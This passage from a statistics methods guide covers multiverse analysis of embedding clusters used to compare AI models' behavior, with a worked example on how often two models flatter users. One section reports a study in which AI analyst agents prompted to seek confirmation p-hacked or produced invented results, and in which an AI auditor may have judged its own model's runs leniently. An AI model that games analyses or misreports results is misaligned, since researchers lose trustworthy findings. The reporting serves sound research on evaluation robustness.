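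If the full set is still too large, the analyst can draw specifications at random, which Linde and colleagues and Short and colleagues both allow. Suppose the analyst runs 100 of the 360 HDBSCAN specifications for one kind of text, and 80% of them support the claim. The share among all 360 is then within about 7 percentage points of 80%, with 95% confidence. A sample is less reliable for finding exceptions. If the result reverses in only 5 of the 360, a random sample of 100 will miss all 5 about 19% of the time. Drawing the sample so that every option appears equally often makes it easier to see which choices matter, but the sample can still miss a rare combination.

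### What to preregister

The analyst can freely explore the discovery half of the data but should register the multiverse before opening the validation half. The registration should state the estimand, every option with its type and the reason for it, the combinations ruled out, the pass mark for embedders and the rule for matching clusters. If the analyst plans to sample specifications, the registration should also include the seed for the draw. Short and colleagues also recommend registering the process that led to these decisions.

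The multiverse also needs a rule for specifications that fail. HDBSCAN may put nearly every response in one cluster or leave most of them unassigned, and a summarizer may refuse to describe harmful text. If it refuses more often for one model's responses, the comparison between models is biased in the same way as the one between German parties. The analyst should report how many specifications failed, which options they shared and how much text each model lost, and should not quietly replace them with ones that worked.

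### Using AI analysts to find options

A single analyst will overlook some reasonable choices. AI agents are a useful source of options because they can now write complete analyses cheaply, but their conclusions are easy to steer.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and let them choose everything else. The three datasets covered red cards in soccer, television news and political views, and the effect of AI assistance on programming speed. The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 generation and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. Each agent received one of five personas. These ranged from one that was told the hypothesis was implausible to one that was encouraged to search for support in the manner of p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant).

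Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the code and outputs of 4,946 runs for problems such as invented results or the wrong estimand, and 3,303 runs passed. The runs that passed still disagreed, even about the direction of the effect on the television question. Moving from the most skeptical persona to the most confirmation-seeking one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

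The audit rejected 57% of runs from the strongest confirmation-seeking persona and 23% from the neutral one, but it didn't remove the effect of the persona. The auditor was one of the four models under test, and its own runs were rejected least often, at 18%. It may have been the best analyst, or it may have judged work like its own by a lower standard. All four models are now more than a generation old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. In any case, the share of AI analysts that support a claim is a poor measure of its robustness, because whoever writes the prompts can change that share.

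*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that extracts the choices from such analyses. Language models read each script and its write-up and record every analytic decision with the lines of code behind it. The system merges decisions that differ only in wording into a single option, and groups mutually exclusive options into forks. It also flags decisions that appear in the code but not in the write-up. A human owner settles doubtful merges and decides which options are acceptable. The viewer for this review doesn't show how an option would change the outcome, which makes it harder to pick options for their results.

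ForkSCOPE doesn't start from a fixed list of decisions, because such lists miss too much. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of 1,120 items recovered in Bertran and colleagues' study were not on the list that study used. In an earlier project, 73 human teams studied immigration policy, and the decisions the organizers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

For an embedding study, the analyst could give 20 neutrally prompted agents the estimand and the discovery half of the data, then collect the choices in their code. The agents might strip formatting before embedding, drop very short responses or handle mixed languages in ways the analyst hadn't considered. Each option would still have to pass the same tests as the analyst's own options. If 18 of the 20 agents use the same embedder, that may only mean the embedder is a popular default.

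## How are the results of a multiverse summarized and tested?

The most useful summary of a multiverse usually gives the range of estimates under each option for the analysis choices that affect the estimates most. A median over all specifications can hide a disagreement between embedders, and the share of specifications that support a finding is not the probability that the finding is true. A permutation test of the whole multiverse can show that two models differ in at least one specification, but it can't identify which specification is right.

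### Twelve estimates of one difference

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B each give ten responses to each of 50 prompts, for 500 responses per model. The analyst wants to know how much more often A flatters the user than B does, in percentage points. In every specification, k-means divides the 1,000 responses into clusters, and the analyst uses hand-labeled responses to find the cluster that captures flattery. The estimate is the percentage of A's responses that fall in that cluster minus the percentage of B's.

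The multiverse includes every combination of two embedders, two inputs to k-means (the full vectors or UMAP's output) and three values of k. All of these options passed the admission tests in the last section.

| | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder 1, no reduction | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Embedder 1, UMAP | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Embedder 2, no reduction | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Embedder 2, UMAP | 2 | 1 | 0 |

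The estimates, in order of size, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The median is 3.5 points, and 11 of the 12 estimates are positive. If each model flatters in about 10% of its responses, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.9 points. An estimate is then significant at the 5% level if it is at least 3.7 points from zero. Six estimates meet this threshold, all from embedder 1.

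The main result is that the size of the difference depends on the embedder. A flatters more often by 4 to 7 points with embedder 1 and by 0 to 3 points with embedder 2. An analyst who reported only a median of 3.5, 11 positive estimates or six significant ones would be accurate but would hide this pattern. The median lies between the two ranges, so it doesn't describe the results from either embedder.

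A specification curve (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020, *Specification curve analysis*) would make this visible. It plots the estimates in order of size and marks the choices behind each one underneath. Here the marks for embedder 2 would fill the left half and those for embedder 1 the right half. The effect of UMAP would be harder to see, because UMAP produces both the lowest and the highest estimates. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*, point out that these plots make combinations of choices hard to follow, since specifications that share a combination can be far apart on the curve.

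### How much each choice contributes

The analyst can measure how much each choice contributes by dividing up the variation in the estimates. Their mean is also 3.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 59.

The estimates average 5.5 with embedder 1 and 1.5 with embedder 2. Each average is 2 points from the overall mean, so the embedder accounts for 12 × 2² = 48 of the 59. The averages for k = 10, 20 and 40 are 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, each over four estimates, so k accounts for 4 × 1² + 4 × 0² + 4 × 1² = 8. The average is 3.5 with and without UMAP, so reduction on its own accounts for nothing.

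The remaining 3 come from the interaction between the embedder and the reduction. UMAP raises every estimate by a point with embedder 1 and lowers every estimate by a point with embedder 2. Each estimate therefore differs by half a point from the value predicted by the separate effects of embedder and k, and the 12 squared differences sum to 12 × 0.5² = 3.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
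|---|---|---|
| Embedder | 48 | 81% |
| k | 8 | 14% |
| Reduction | 0 | 0% |
| Embedder and reduction in combination | 3 | 5% |
| Total | 59 | 100% |

UMAP changes every estimate, but the value for reduction is zero because those changes go in opposite directions and average out. An analyst who dropped UMAP from the multiverse because of that zero would shrink the average gap between the embedders from 4 points to 3.

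The steady fall with k also needs an explanation. If the cluster at k = 40 held just over half as much of each model's flattery as the one at k = 10, the difference would shrink from 4.5 points to 2.5 with no change in the models' behavior. The analyst can check this by comparing the clusters' recall of the hand-labeled flattery. If recall falls as k rises, the three values of k belong in separate multiverses.

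### Testing all the specifications together

Simonsohn and colleagues also proposed testing all the estimates jointly against the hypothesis that there is no effect in any specification. *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial* (2019) lists possible statistics for the test, including the median estimate and the share of estimates with the more common sign. For the median in this example, the test has four steps:

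1. Shuffle the names A and B among the 20 responses to each prompt.
2. Recompute all 12 estimates with the same shuffled names, leaving the clusters as they are.
3. Record the median of the 12.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times, count the medians that are at least 3.5 points from zero in either direction, add one and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

Shuffling within prompts gives each model ten responses to every prompt in every round, so a prompt that elicits flattery from all models can't create a difference between them. Using the same shuffle for all 12 specifications preserves the correlations between their estimates.

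As in the earlier test based on mutual information, the clusters can stay fixed because the clustering algorithm didn't use the names. The choice of flattery cluster can also stay fixed because the people who labeled the examples didn't see the names. The test needs only a table with 1,000 rows and 12 columns that records which responses are in each specification's flattery cluster.

This shortcut fails if the names influenced an earlier step. For example, if the analyst had picked the cluster with the largest difference between A and B in each specification, they would have to pick again by the same rule after every shuffle, because the largest of 40 differences is often sizable by chance. They would also have to recluster after every shuffle if they had prepared the vectors by subtracting each model's own mean.

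### Why twelve estimates are not twelve pieces of evidence

How unusual a median of 3.5 would be by chance depends on how strongly the estimates are correlated. The calculation is easier for the mean, which is also 3.5 here. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of r when there is no true difference, the standard deviation of the mean is

1.9 × √((1 + 11r) / 12).

| Correlation between estimates (r) | Standard deviation of the mean | Approximate p-value for a mean of 3.5 |
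|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.72 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.07 |

All the specifications use the same 1,000 responses, so a high correlation is more realistic. The first row would apply if each specification had its own 1,000. The permutation test accounts for the correlation automatically. Adding specifications would barely reduce the standard deviation, because at r = 0.8 even an unlimited number would leave it at 1.70. Reducing it much further would require more responses.

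Agreement on the sign is even weaker evidence. If there were no true difference and the estimates were independent, at least 11 of 12 would have the same sign only 0.6% of the time. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, this would happen nearly 60% of the time.

### What a significant joint test means

If the test rejects its null hypothesis, in at least one specification the model that wrote a response is related to whether the response falls in the flattery cluster. The estimates from embedder 1 alone could produce this result.

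The test can't show that the cluster captures flattery rather than writing style. A test based on the median can also miss a real difference. If the models differed in only five of the 12 specifications, the median could still be close to zero.

The developers of one R package for specification curves long hesitated to include the joint test. They explain in *Inference with specification curve analysis* that they were unsure when the test is appropriate, partly because of Del Giudice and Gangestad's criticisms. Those criticisms apply here too, because a p-value for a mixture of good and bad specifications is hard to interpret.

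### Which specifications, and which prompts?

Singling out the estimate of 7 points after a significant joint test requires a stricter threshold, because the largest of 12 estimates tends to be large by chance. The analyst can record the largest of the 12 estimates in each shuffle, ignoring sign, and accept only the real estimates that exceed 95% of those maxima. If the estimates were independent, the threshold would be about 5.4 points and three would pass. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 3.7 points and six would pass. The actual threshold is somewhere in between.

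Vesely and Andreella's (2026) *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* presents a method that produces adjusted p-values for individual specifications, a joint p-value, and a lower bound on how many specifications have a true effect. Researchers can then choose which specification to report after seeing the results, without raising the false positive rate.

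Their method is designed for grouped data, such as responses to the same prompt. In the simplest case, the analyst subtracts B's share of flattering responses from A's for each prompt, then randomly flips the signs of these differences. Flipping a sign is equivalent to swapping the labels A and B on all responses to that prompt. The analyst applies the same flips to every specification, which again preserves the correlations.

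Shuffling within prompts tests for a difference only on the 50 prompts in the evaluation. Suppose the true difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a new set of 50 prompts, the standard error is then √(1.9² + 10²/50), or about 2.4 points. An estimate must now be at least 4.6 points from zero to be significant, so the estimate of 4 is no longer significant. Flipping signs accounts for this variation, but it requires a fair number of prompts. With five prompts there are only 32 patterns of signs, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06.

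Another option is the e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. An e-value of 20 or more therefore occurs by chance at most 5% of the time. E-values are convenient for a multiverse because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however correlated they are. However, *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) found that they had only moderate power unless the sample or the effect was large. They also had slightly less power than a standard correction of p-values, except in large multiverses. For 12 specifications and one dataset, the permutation test is the better choice.

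### Ranking the choices with DECIDE

When there are many choices, analysts often fit a regression that predicts the estimate from the options and treat its coefficients as measures of each choice's importance. In the example, a regression without interactions would give reduction a coefficient of zero, even though using UMAP changes every estimate.

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DECIDE, which measures the importance of a choice directly from the estimates. The analyst groups the specifications that differ only in that choice, measures the spread of the estimates within each group, and summarizes the spreads across groups. If the analyst uses the variance to measure spread and the mean to summarize it, the result is the choice's total effect, which includes its interactions. To get the main effect, the analyst instead averages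 the estimates for each option and then takes the variance of those averages.

For the embedder, there are six groups of two estimates. Without reduction, the two are always 3 points apart, which gives a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. With UMAP, they are 5 points apart, which gives 2.5² = 6.25. The total effect is the average of these variances, 4.25. The main effect is the variance of the two embedders' mean estimates, 5.5 and 1.5, which is 4.

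| Choice | Main effect | Total effect | Largest change from this choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder | 4.00 | 4.25 | 5 points |
| k | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 points |
| Reduction | 0 | 0.25 | 1 point |

The variance of all 12 estimates is 59/12, or 4.92. The total effects add up to slightly more because those of the embedder and the reduction both include the interaction between them.

Interactions also matter in real multiverses. Rewolinski and colleagues reanalyzed 1,728 specifications from a dispute over whether hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths. Whether to log-transform storm damage had the third-largest total effect of seven choices, but only 0.1% of that effect was a main effect. A regression that explained only about half of the variance in the estimates ranked the same choice last.

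Nobody knows the true importance of each choice in real data, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether the rankings were stable. They fixed one choice at a time and ranked the others again. In the hurricane data, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.86 on average for DECIDE's total effects and 0.69 for regression. A random-forest method that includes interactions reached 0.85, so most of DECIDE's advantage over regression seems to come from counting interactions.

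Average importance can hide a rare but serious problem. Rewolinski and colleagues built a multiverse of 4,096 specifications from 12 yes-or-no choices, with accuracy as the outcome. One choice lowered accuracy by 0.30, but only when six other choices were all set to "yes", so the drop occurred in 32 specifications. This choice ranked last in importance when they averaged the variance, but first when they measured spread by the range and summarized it by the maximum.

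Embedding clusters carry a similar risk, since a large minimum cluster size may hurt the results only when another choice has left few flattering responses. An analyst should look at the largest change from each choice as well as the average. One bad run can determine the maximum, so it is worth rerunning the combination of choices that produced it with other random seeds before drawing a conclusion.

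Some choices, such as UMAP's number of neighbors, apply only to part of the multiverse. Rewolinski and colleagues recommend calculating the importance of such a choice only where it applies and reporting what share of the multiverse that is. Importance also depends on which options the analyst includes. In the example, leaving out k = 20 would raise the total effect of k from 0.67 to 1, because only the two extremes would remain.

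### Why the share of specifications is not a probability

Half of the 12 estimates are significant, but this doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that A flatters more often. Hall and colleagues call this misreading an "illusion of probability". The specifications in a multiverse are neither a random sample of all reasonable analyses nor independent of one another.

An analyst can change the share of significant estimates without learning anything new about the models. Suppose the analyst adds a second distance metric for embedder 1 only, and it gives the same six estimates. The multiverse now has 18 specifications, the median rises from 3.5 to 5, and the share rises from 50% to 67%. If the analyst instead adds an embedder closely related to embedder 2 that gives the same six estimates as embedder 2, the median falls to 2 and the share to 33%. The permutation test still controls false positives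 in both cases, because the shuffled results include the same duplicates, but it tests a different median.

Short and colleagues say that treating overlapping specifications as separate evidence is a form of pseudoreplication, and they recommend reporting how similar the processed datasets are. With embedding clusters, the analyst can report how much the flattery clusters overlap.

Hall and colleagues recommend treating each estimate as a possible result of a reasonable analysis, and not assuming that an estimate is more likely to be correct because it occurs more often. Differences of 0 and 7 points are then both possible, and the analyst has to examine the specifications behind them to decide which is more credible. The weakness is that adding specifications can widen the range but never narrow it, so one poor specification can make the range uninformative.

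In the example, the most useful next step is to read the responses on which the embedders disagree. The average gap of 4 points between them is a net difference of only 20 responses out of 500, although more may have changed clusters in both directions. A few hours of reading could show whether embedder 2 is missing flattery that embedder 1 detects, or embedder 1 is exaggerating the difference by putting merely cheerful responses in the flattery cluster. Running a hundred more specifications probably wouldn't resolve this.

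### Do the same choices matter in new data?

The same choice can matter much more in one dataset than in another. *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse* (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) examined ten projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiment under a shared protocol. The projects covered 211 samples of participants and, counting each outcome separately, 294 studies. For each study, the paper varied the rules for excluding participants and calculating scores, which typically gave thousands of specifications.

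The same choice often had different effects in different laboratories. In a project on whether a demanding task impairs performance on the next one, the accuracy required of participants mattered most in one laboratory and the outlier rule in another. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found no pattern in these differences and concluded that the results of a multiverse analysis often fail to replicate in new samples. Parsons (2022), in *Exploring reliability heterogeneity with multiverse analyses*, similarly found that data-processing decisions had unpredictable effects on measurement reliability.

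Olsson-Collentine and colleagues propose an index called underlying multiverse variability, the standard deviation of one study's estimates across all specifications. For outcomes measured as standardized mean differences, its median was 0.11 standard deviations. In the most extreme case, a laboratory's estimate could change by 1.27. The index was not reliably lower in larger samples, and its median correlation with sample size was only 0.09. But when the researchers combined the laboratories in each project, the index fell to between 0.02 and 0.04 because the unsystematic effects largely canceled out.

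In the flattery example, the index is √(59/12), or about 2.2 points, slightly more than the standard error of 1.9. Comparing the two quickly shows readers that the analysis choices matter about as much as sampling error. But the index, like the median, depends on which options are in the multiverse. It also doesn't show that most of the variation comes from the choice of embedder, because the same twelve values would give the same index even if they were unrelated to the embedder.

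The effects of switching embedders may repeat across datasets more often than the effects of the choices in the psychology projects did. Most of those choices removed participants from samples that were often small, so their effects partly depended on who happened to be removed. Switching embedders leaves the responses unchanged, and an embedder that is poor at detecting flattery in one dataset will probably be poor at it in the next. The psychology projects didn't test this, because they involved no embedders.

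An analyst can test the ranking of the choices by splitting the 50 prompts into two halves and calculating the sums of squares separately in each. With 25 prompts, the standard error of each estimate rises to about 2.7 points, so the small effects of k and UMAP could easily switch ranks by chance. If embedder 1 gives clearly higher estimates in both halves, the gap between the embedders is probably systematic. If the gap appears in only one half, the analyst shouldn't assume that the embedder will matter most in the next evaluation.

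## How should a finding from clusters be reported?

Researchers who report a finding from clusters should state which analysis choices it depends on, and keep enough material for another team to repeat the work. No published guideline seems to cover embedding clusters specifically, but guidance on clustering, multiverse analysis and transcript analysis covers many of the steps separately.

### Seven steps, in order

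1. State the claim and the estimand. Chang and colleagues recommend questions with measurable answers, so vulnerability to a disease, for example, has to become something like time to death.
2. Split the responses by prompt and register the multiverse, along with the result that would count as support, such as a difference of at least 2 points with a confidence interval that excludes zero.
3. Explore one part of the data. The team reads clusters and writes a definition of the behavior. If it discovers a mistake in the plan, such as an embedder that cuts off most responses, it can correct the plan and record the change, as long as nobody has opened the held-out part.
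4. Check stability on the same part, using new seeds and resampled prompts. If the cluster doesn't return, the team should skip the next two steps and report the cluster as a lead.
5. Run every specification on the held-out part. If the results make the team want to change the multiverse, the held-out part becomes exploration data, and a fair test needs new responses. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *TRANSECT*, apply the same rule to the categories that language models use to label transcripts of AI agents.
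6. Count the behavior again without clusters, in fresh responses. Pilditch and colleagues' software can also replace a category's name with a neutral label while keeping its definition. If "category 1" and "flattery" give counts that differ by more than repeated runs do, the judge may be reacting to the word as well as the definition.
7. Report the estimates together with the choices behind them.

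Dividing the work helps enforce this order, which makes it harder to choose analyses by their results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used Claude agents to run a multiverse for each of 324 finance papers. The agents that rebuilt the data could not regress any outcome on the treatment, and one agent fixed the grid of specifications before any agent estimated an alternative. In a behavioral evaluation, the people who choose the flattery cluster could work without seeing which model wrote each response.

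### What another team needs

Published cluster analyses often lack details that a second team would need. *Subtyping of common complex diseases and disorders by integrating heterogeneous data* notes that reports frequently omit the scaling of the variables and the values of the criteria used to choose the number of clusters, among other details, and calls for minimum reporting requirements. *Good things come in threes* (2026) also finds that cluster studies rarely describe their methods in enough detail.

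Lisik, Shah and colleagues (2025) knew of no reporting guideline for cluster analysis and are developing one, called TRoCA, as described in *Protocol for development of a checklist and guideline for transparent reporting*. They planned to finish the manuscript by the end of January 2026, but no published version seems to have appeared by early December. The guideline will leave out matters specific to one type of data, so it may include little about embedders.

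TRIPOD-LLM, which covers studies that use large language models, is probably the closest guideline for the naming step. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogs reporting guidelines for health research, lists it. *An international consensus on core reproducibility items in research* sets out 31 items for research in general.

The table combines these sources with the choices that earlier sections found to matter.

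| Group | What to record | Closest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The source responses, how the team selected them, and the exact text embedded, including any prompt, summary or cut | Pilditch and colleagues, for transcripts; none for embedder input |
| Embedder | Name, version, date of the run, length limit, any instruction or prefix, normalization and centering | None for this use |
| Distance and reduction | Metric, reduction method, all its settings and the software version | *Subtyping of common complex diseases and disorders by integrating heterogeneous data*, for scaling only |
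| Clustering | Algorithm, all settings including defaults, number of restarts, seeds, and the score of every k tried | The same paper; later, perhaps, TRoCA |
| Naming | Full prompt, model and version, and how the team picked the texts it read | TRIPOD-LLM, for language models in general |
| Multiverse | Every option and its reason, excluded combinations, failed specifications and any sampling | Short and colleagues |
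| Results | Each response's cluster in every specification, the estimates, stability scores, and human and judge labels | Pilditch and colleagues, for judge labels |
| Vectors | The stored embeddings, with an identifier for each response | None for this use |

Stored embeddings matter most when the embedder runs on a company's servers, because nobody can recompute the vectors if the company withdraws it. A million vectors of 768 numbers take only about 3 gigabytes. Others can use the stored vectors to repeat the analysis of the old responses, but they need the embedder itself to place new responses in the same clusters. At least one embedder in the multiverse should therefore have downloadable weights.

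Pilditch and colleagues warn that a repeated run may reuse saved responses instead of calling the language model again. A team that runs the naming prompt five times could then get five identical names and wrongly conclude that the naming is stable. The team has to start each run with an empty cache to measure the variation.

Code records what a team did but often not why. *Code availability is not enough* (2026) proposes a file that lists each decision and its objective. A reader can then describe an alternative in plain language, and a language model can write the code for it. For instance, if the file says the team used UMAP to make dense regions easier to find, a reader might ask for PCA instead.

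### Wording for four outcomes

None of these guidelines seems to prescribe wording for the results of a cluster multiverse, so the wording in the table is this reference's own proposal. Capital letters other than A and B stand for values or names to fill in.

| Outcome | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| The finding holds in all admissible specifications | "Model A did X more often than model B in all N specifications, by L to U points. A count without clusters gave a difference of D points." |
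| It holds only with some embedders | "With embedder E, model A did X more often by L to U points. With embedder F, we found no clear difference. We draw no overall conclusion from the clusters." |
| Only its direction holds | "Model A did X more often in every specification, but the difference ranged from L to U points, so we give no single figure." |
| The cluster is unstable | "Some responses suggest that model A may do X. The cluster that led us to them did not return reliably (mean Jaccard index J), so we give examples but no frequency." |

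In the first case, "all" must mean every specification in the registered plan. If two of 90 failed to run, the sentence should read "all 88 that ran" and include the names of the two that didn't.

In the second case, if both embedders passed the validity check beforehand, the team should report both results rather than decide afterward that the embedder with the inconvenient result was unsuitable.

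The third case is probably common. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 published studies. 34% of the reanalyses gave the same effect size as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. A shared direction is weak evidence on its own, so the team should also report the joint test or the recount.

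An unstable cluster can still lead researchers to a real behavior, but a report should mention the instability wherever it discusses the cluster, including in the abstract. For example, *Can Unsupervised Machine Learning Support Malnutrition Risk Screening in Older Adults?* reports a Jaccard index of 0.552 for the least stable of its three clusters, below the usual minimum of 0.6, and qualifies that cluster throughout. It also reports that one criterion favored five clusters and two others favored two.

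### The same result, reported well and badly

The invented flattery example from the last section is a case of the second outcome. A good short report might read:

> We compared how often models A and B flatter users. Before seeing these results, we fixed 12 specifications, combining two embedders, full vectors or UMAP, and 10, 20 or 40 clusters. We ran all 12 on 1,000 responses to 50 held-out prompts. The result depends on the embedder. The share of responses in the flattery cluster was 4 to 7 percentage points higher for A with embedder 1, but 0 to 3 points higher with embedder 2. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Changing the number of clusters moved the estimates by up to 2 points, and adding UMAP moved them by 1. We then used a judge, calibrated separately for each model, to count flattery without clusters in responses to 50 new prompts. A's flattery rate was 4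 points higher (95% interval: −3 to 11). We therefore cannot say whether A flatters more often than B. Our code, vectors and cluster assignments are available.

The recount is also invented. Its interval is wide because it allows for differences between prompts and for errors in the judge's calibration. Counting without clusters avoids errors from the embedder but isn't necessarily precise.

A poor report of the same clusters might read:

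> Cluster analysis of 1,000 responses showed that model A is more flattering than model B. The result was robust across a multiverse of 12 specifications. Eleven estimates were positive, with a median of 3.5 points, and six were statistically significant. The clusters were stable.

All the numbers in the report are correct, but readers can't tell that all six significant estimates come from one embedder, or that the other embedder's estimates go as low as zero. They may also mistake 11 positive estimates for 11 confirmations. The report omits the recount and doesn't say whether the team chose the specifications before seeing the results.

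The last sentence gives no stability score, so readers can't check it. *Challenges of Clustering Multimodal Clinical Data* found the same problem in its review of asthma studies, only 17% of which tested stability. Of the 30 studies that assessed either stability or quality, 21 reported what they found, often in a single sentence without evidence.

Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, cite a review in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses focused on the estimates and treated the individual specifications behind them as less relevant.

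### Four practical objections

Computing is often a smaller part of the cost of a multiverse analysis than people's time. The flattery example needs two sets of vectors and two UMAP runs, and k-means takes seconds on 1,000 responses. The finance project shows that agents can do much of the programming. People's time is harder to save, because finding the flattery cluster and calibrating the judge both require hand-labeled responses. A team short of money should therefore cut specifications before labels. For very large multiverses, Short and colleagues describe methods that run a sample of specifications and predict the results of the rest. A team that uses these methods should validate the predictions and say which results it predicted.

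Readers may also find a multiverse overwhelming. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects. The usual plots don't help much. In the dispute about hurricane names, adding two decisions about extreme data points raised the number of specifications from 144 to 1,728. Linde and colleagues found it hard to match estimates to choices on a specification curve with 144 specifications and nearly impossible with 1,728. The original curve showed only 250 of the 1,728. A density plot, which draws the distribution of the estimates as a smooth curve, stays readable with any number of specifications but doesn't show the choices behind them.

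*Visualizing vastness* proposes a plot that puts a density curve above a heat map of how common each option is at each estimate size. Linde and colleagues object that a decision with many options takes up the most space in this plot even if it hardly matters. They recommend a decision tree pruned to the most important choices. For the flattery example, the tree could have a single split, with 4 to 7 points under embedder 1 and 0 to 3 under embedder 2. With only 12 estimates, a plain table works just as well. Short and colleagues say that authors should explain the pattern in words instead of leaving readers to work it out from a plot.

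Private transcripts are a more serious obstacle. The team can still publish its code, its settings and a table with one row per response, giving the model, a prompt number and the response's cluster in each specification. An outsider could use the flattery example's table to recompute all 12 estimates and rerun the permutation test without reading any text. Publishing the vectors is riskier, because outsiders can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. Outsiders can't tell from the table whether the flattery cluster contains flattery, so the team could give an independent reader access to the transcripts or repeat the analysis on public prompts. Outsiders could also submit alternative specifications for the team to run.

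Settings can be sensitive too, like Clio's cluster counts. A team that withholds some of them should say which and why.

Selective publication has no complete remedy. A team can run a multiverse, dislike the result and publish nothing, or publish a different multiverse. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* points out that authors can still add or omit paths selectively, and proposes collecting the analysis choices from other researchers. This makes it harder to bias the multiverse but doesn't force anyone to publish it. Public preregistration at least lets others notice a missing result, and with a registered report the journal will notice too. *TOP 2025*, an update to guidelines on research transparency, lists registered reports and multiverse studies among the ways to verify results. Companies that test their own models rarely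 publish through journals, but they could register a plan and commit to a release date.

### If a team can afford only three or four extra analyses

A small team should first read 50 random responses from the cluster, which takes about an hour. If 45 of them show the behavior, the cluster's precision is about 90%, give or take 8 points. If only 20 do, further clustering is unlikely to make the claim valid.

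Suppose the flattery team's original analysis used embedder 1, the full vectors and k = 20. With three more analyses, the team can test every combination of two unrelated embedders and two values of k.

| | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedder 1 | 5 (original) | 4 |
| Embedder 2 | 2 | 1 |

Changing the embedder lowers the estimate by 3 points at either k, while changing k lowers it by 1 point with either embedder. The team can find the same main problem with four analyses as with twelve, but can't measure the effect of UMAP with those four.

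A fourth extra analysis should repeat the original with a new seed, so that readers can compare the 3-point gap between the embedders with the difference caused by the seed alone. If the pipeline uses UMAP and HDBSCAN, this analysis should have higher priority, and minimum cluster size should replace k as the setting to vary.

The team should choose the extra analyses before running them, report all of them, and name the alternatives it tried instead of calling the result robust. It can also count the behavior by hand in 100 fresh responses from each model. If both models flatter in about 10% of responses, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the count can detect a gap of 15 points but can't confirm one of 4. If the results differ between embedders and the hand count doesn't resolve the difference, the team should publish the finding as a lead to investigate, with examples.
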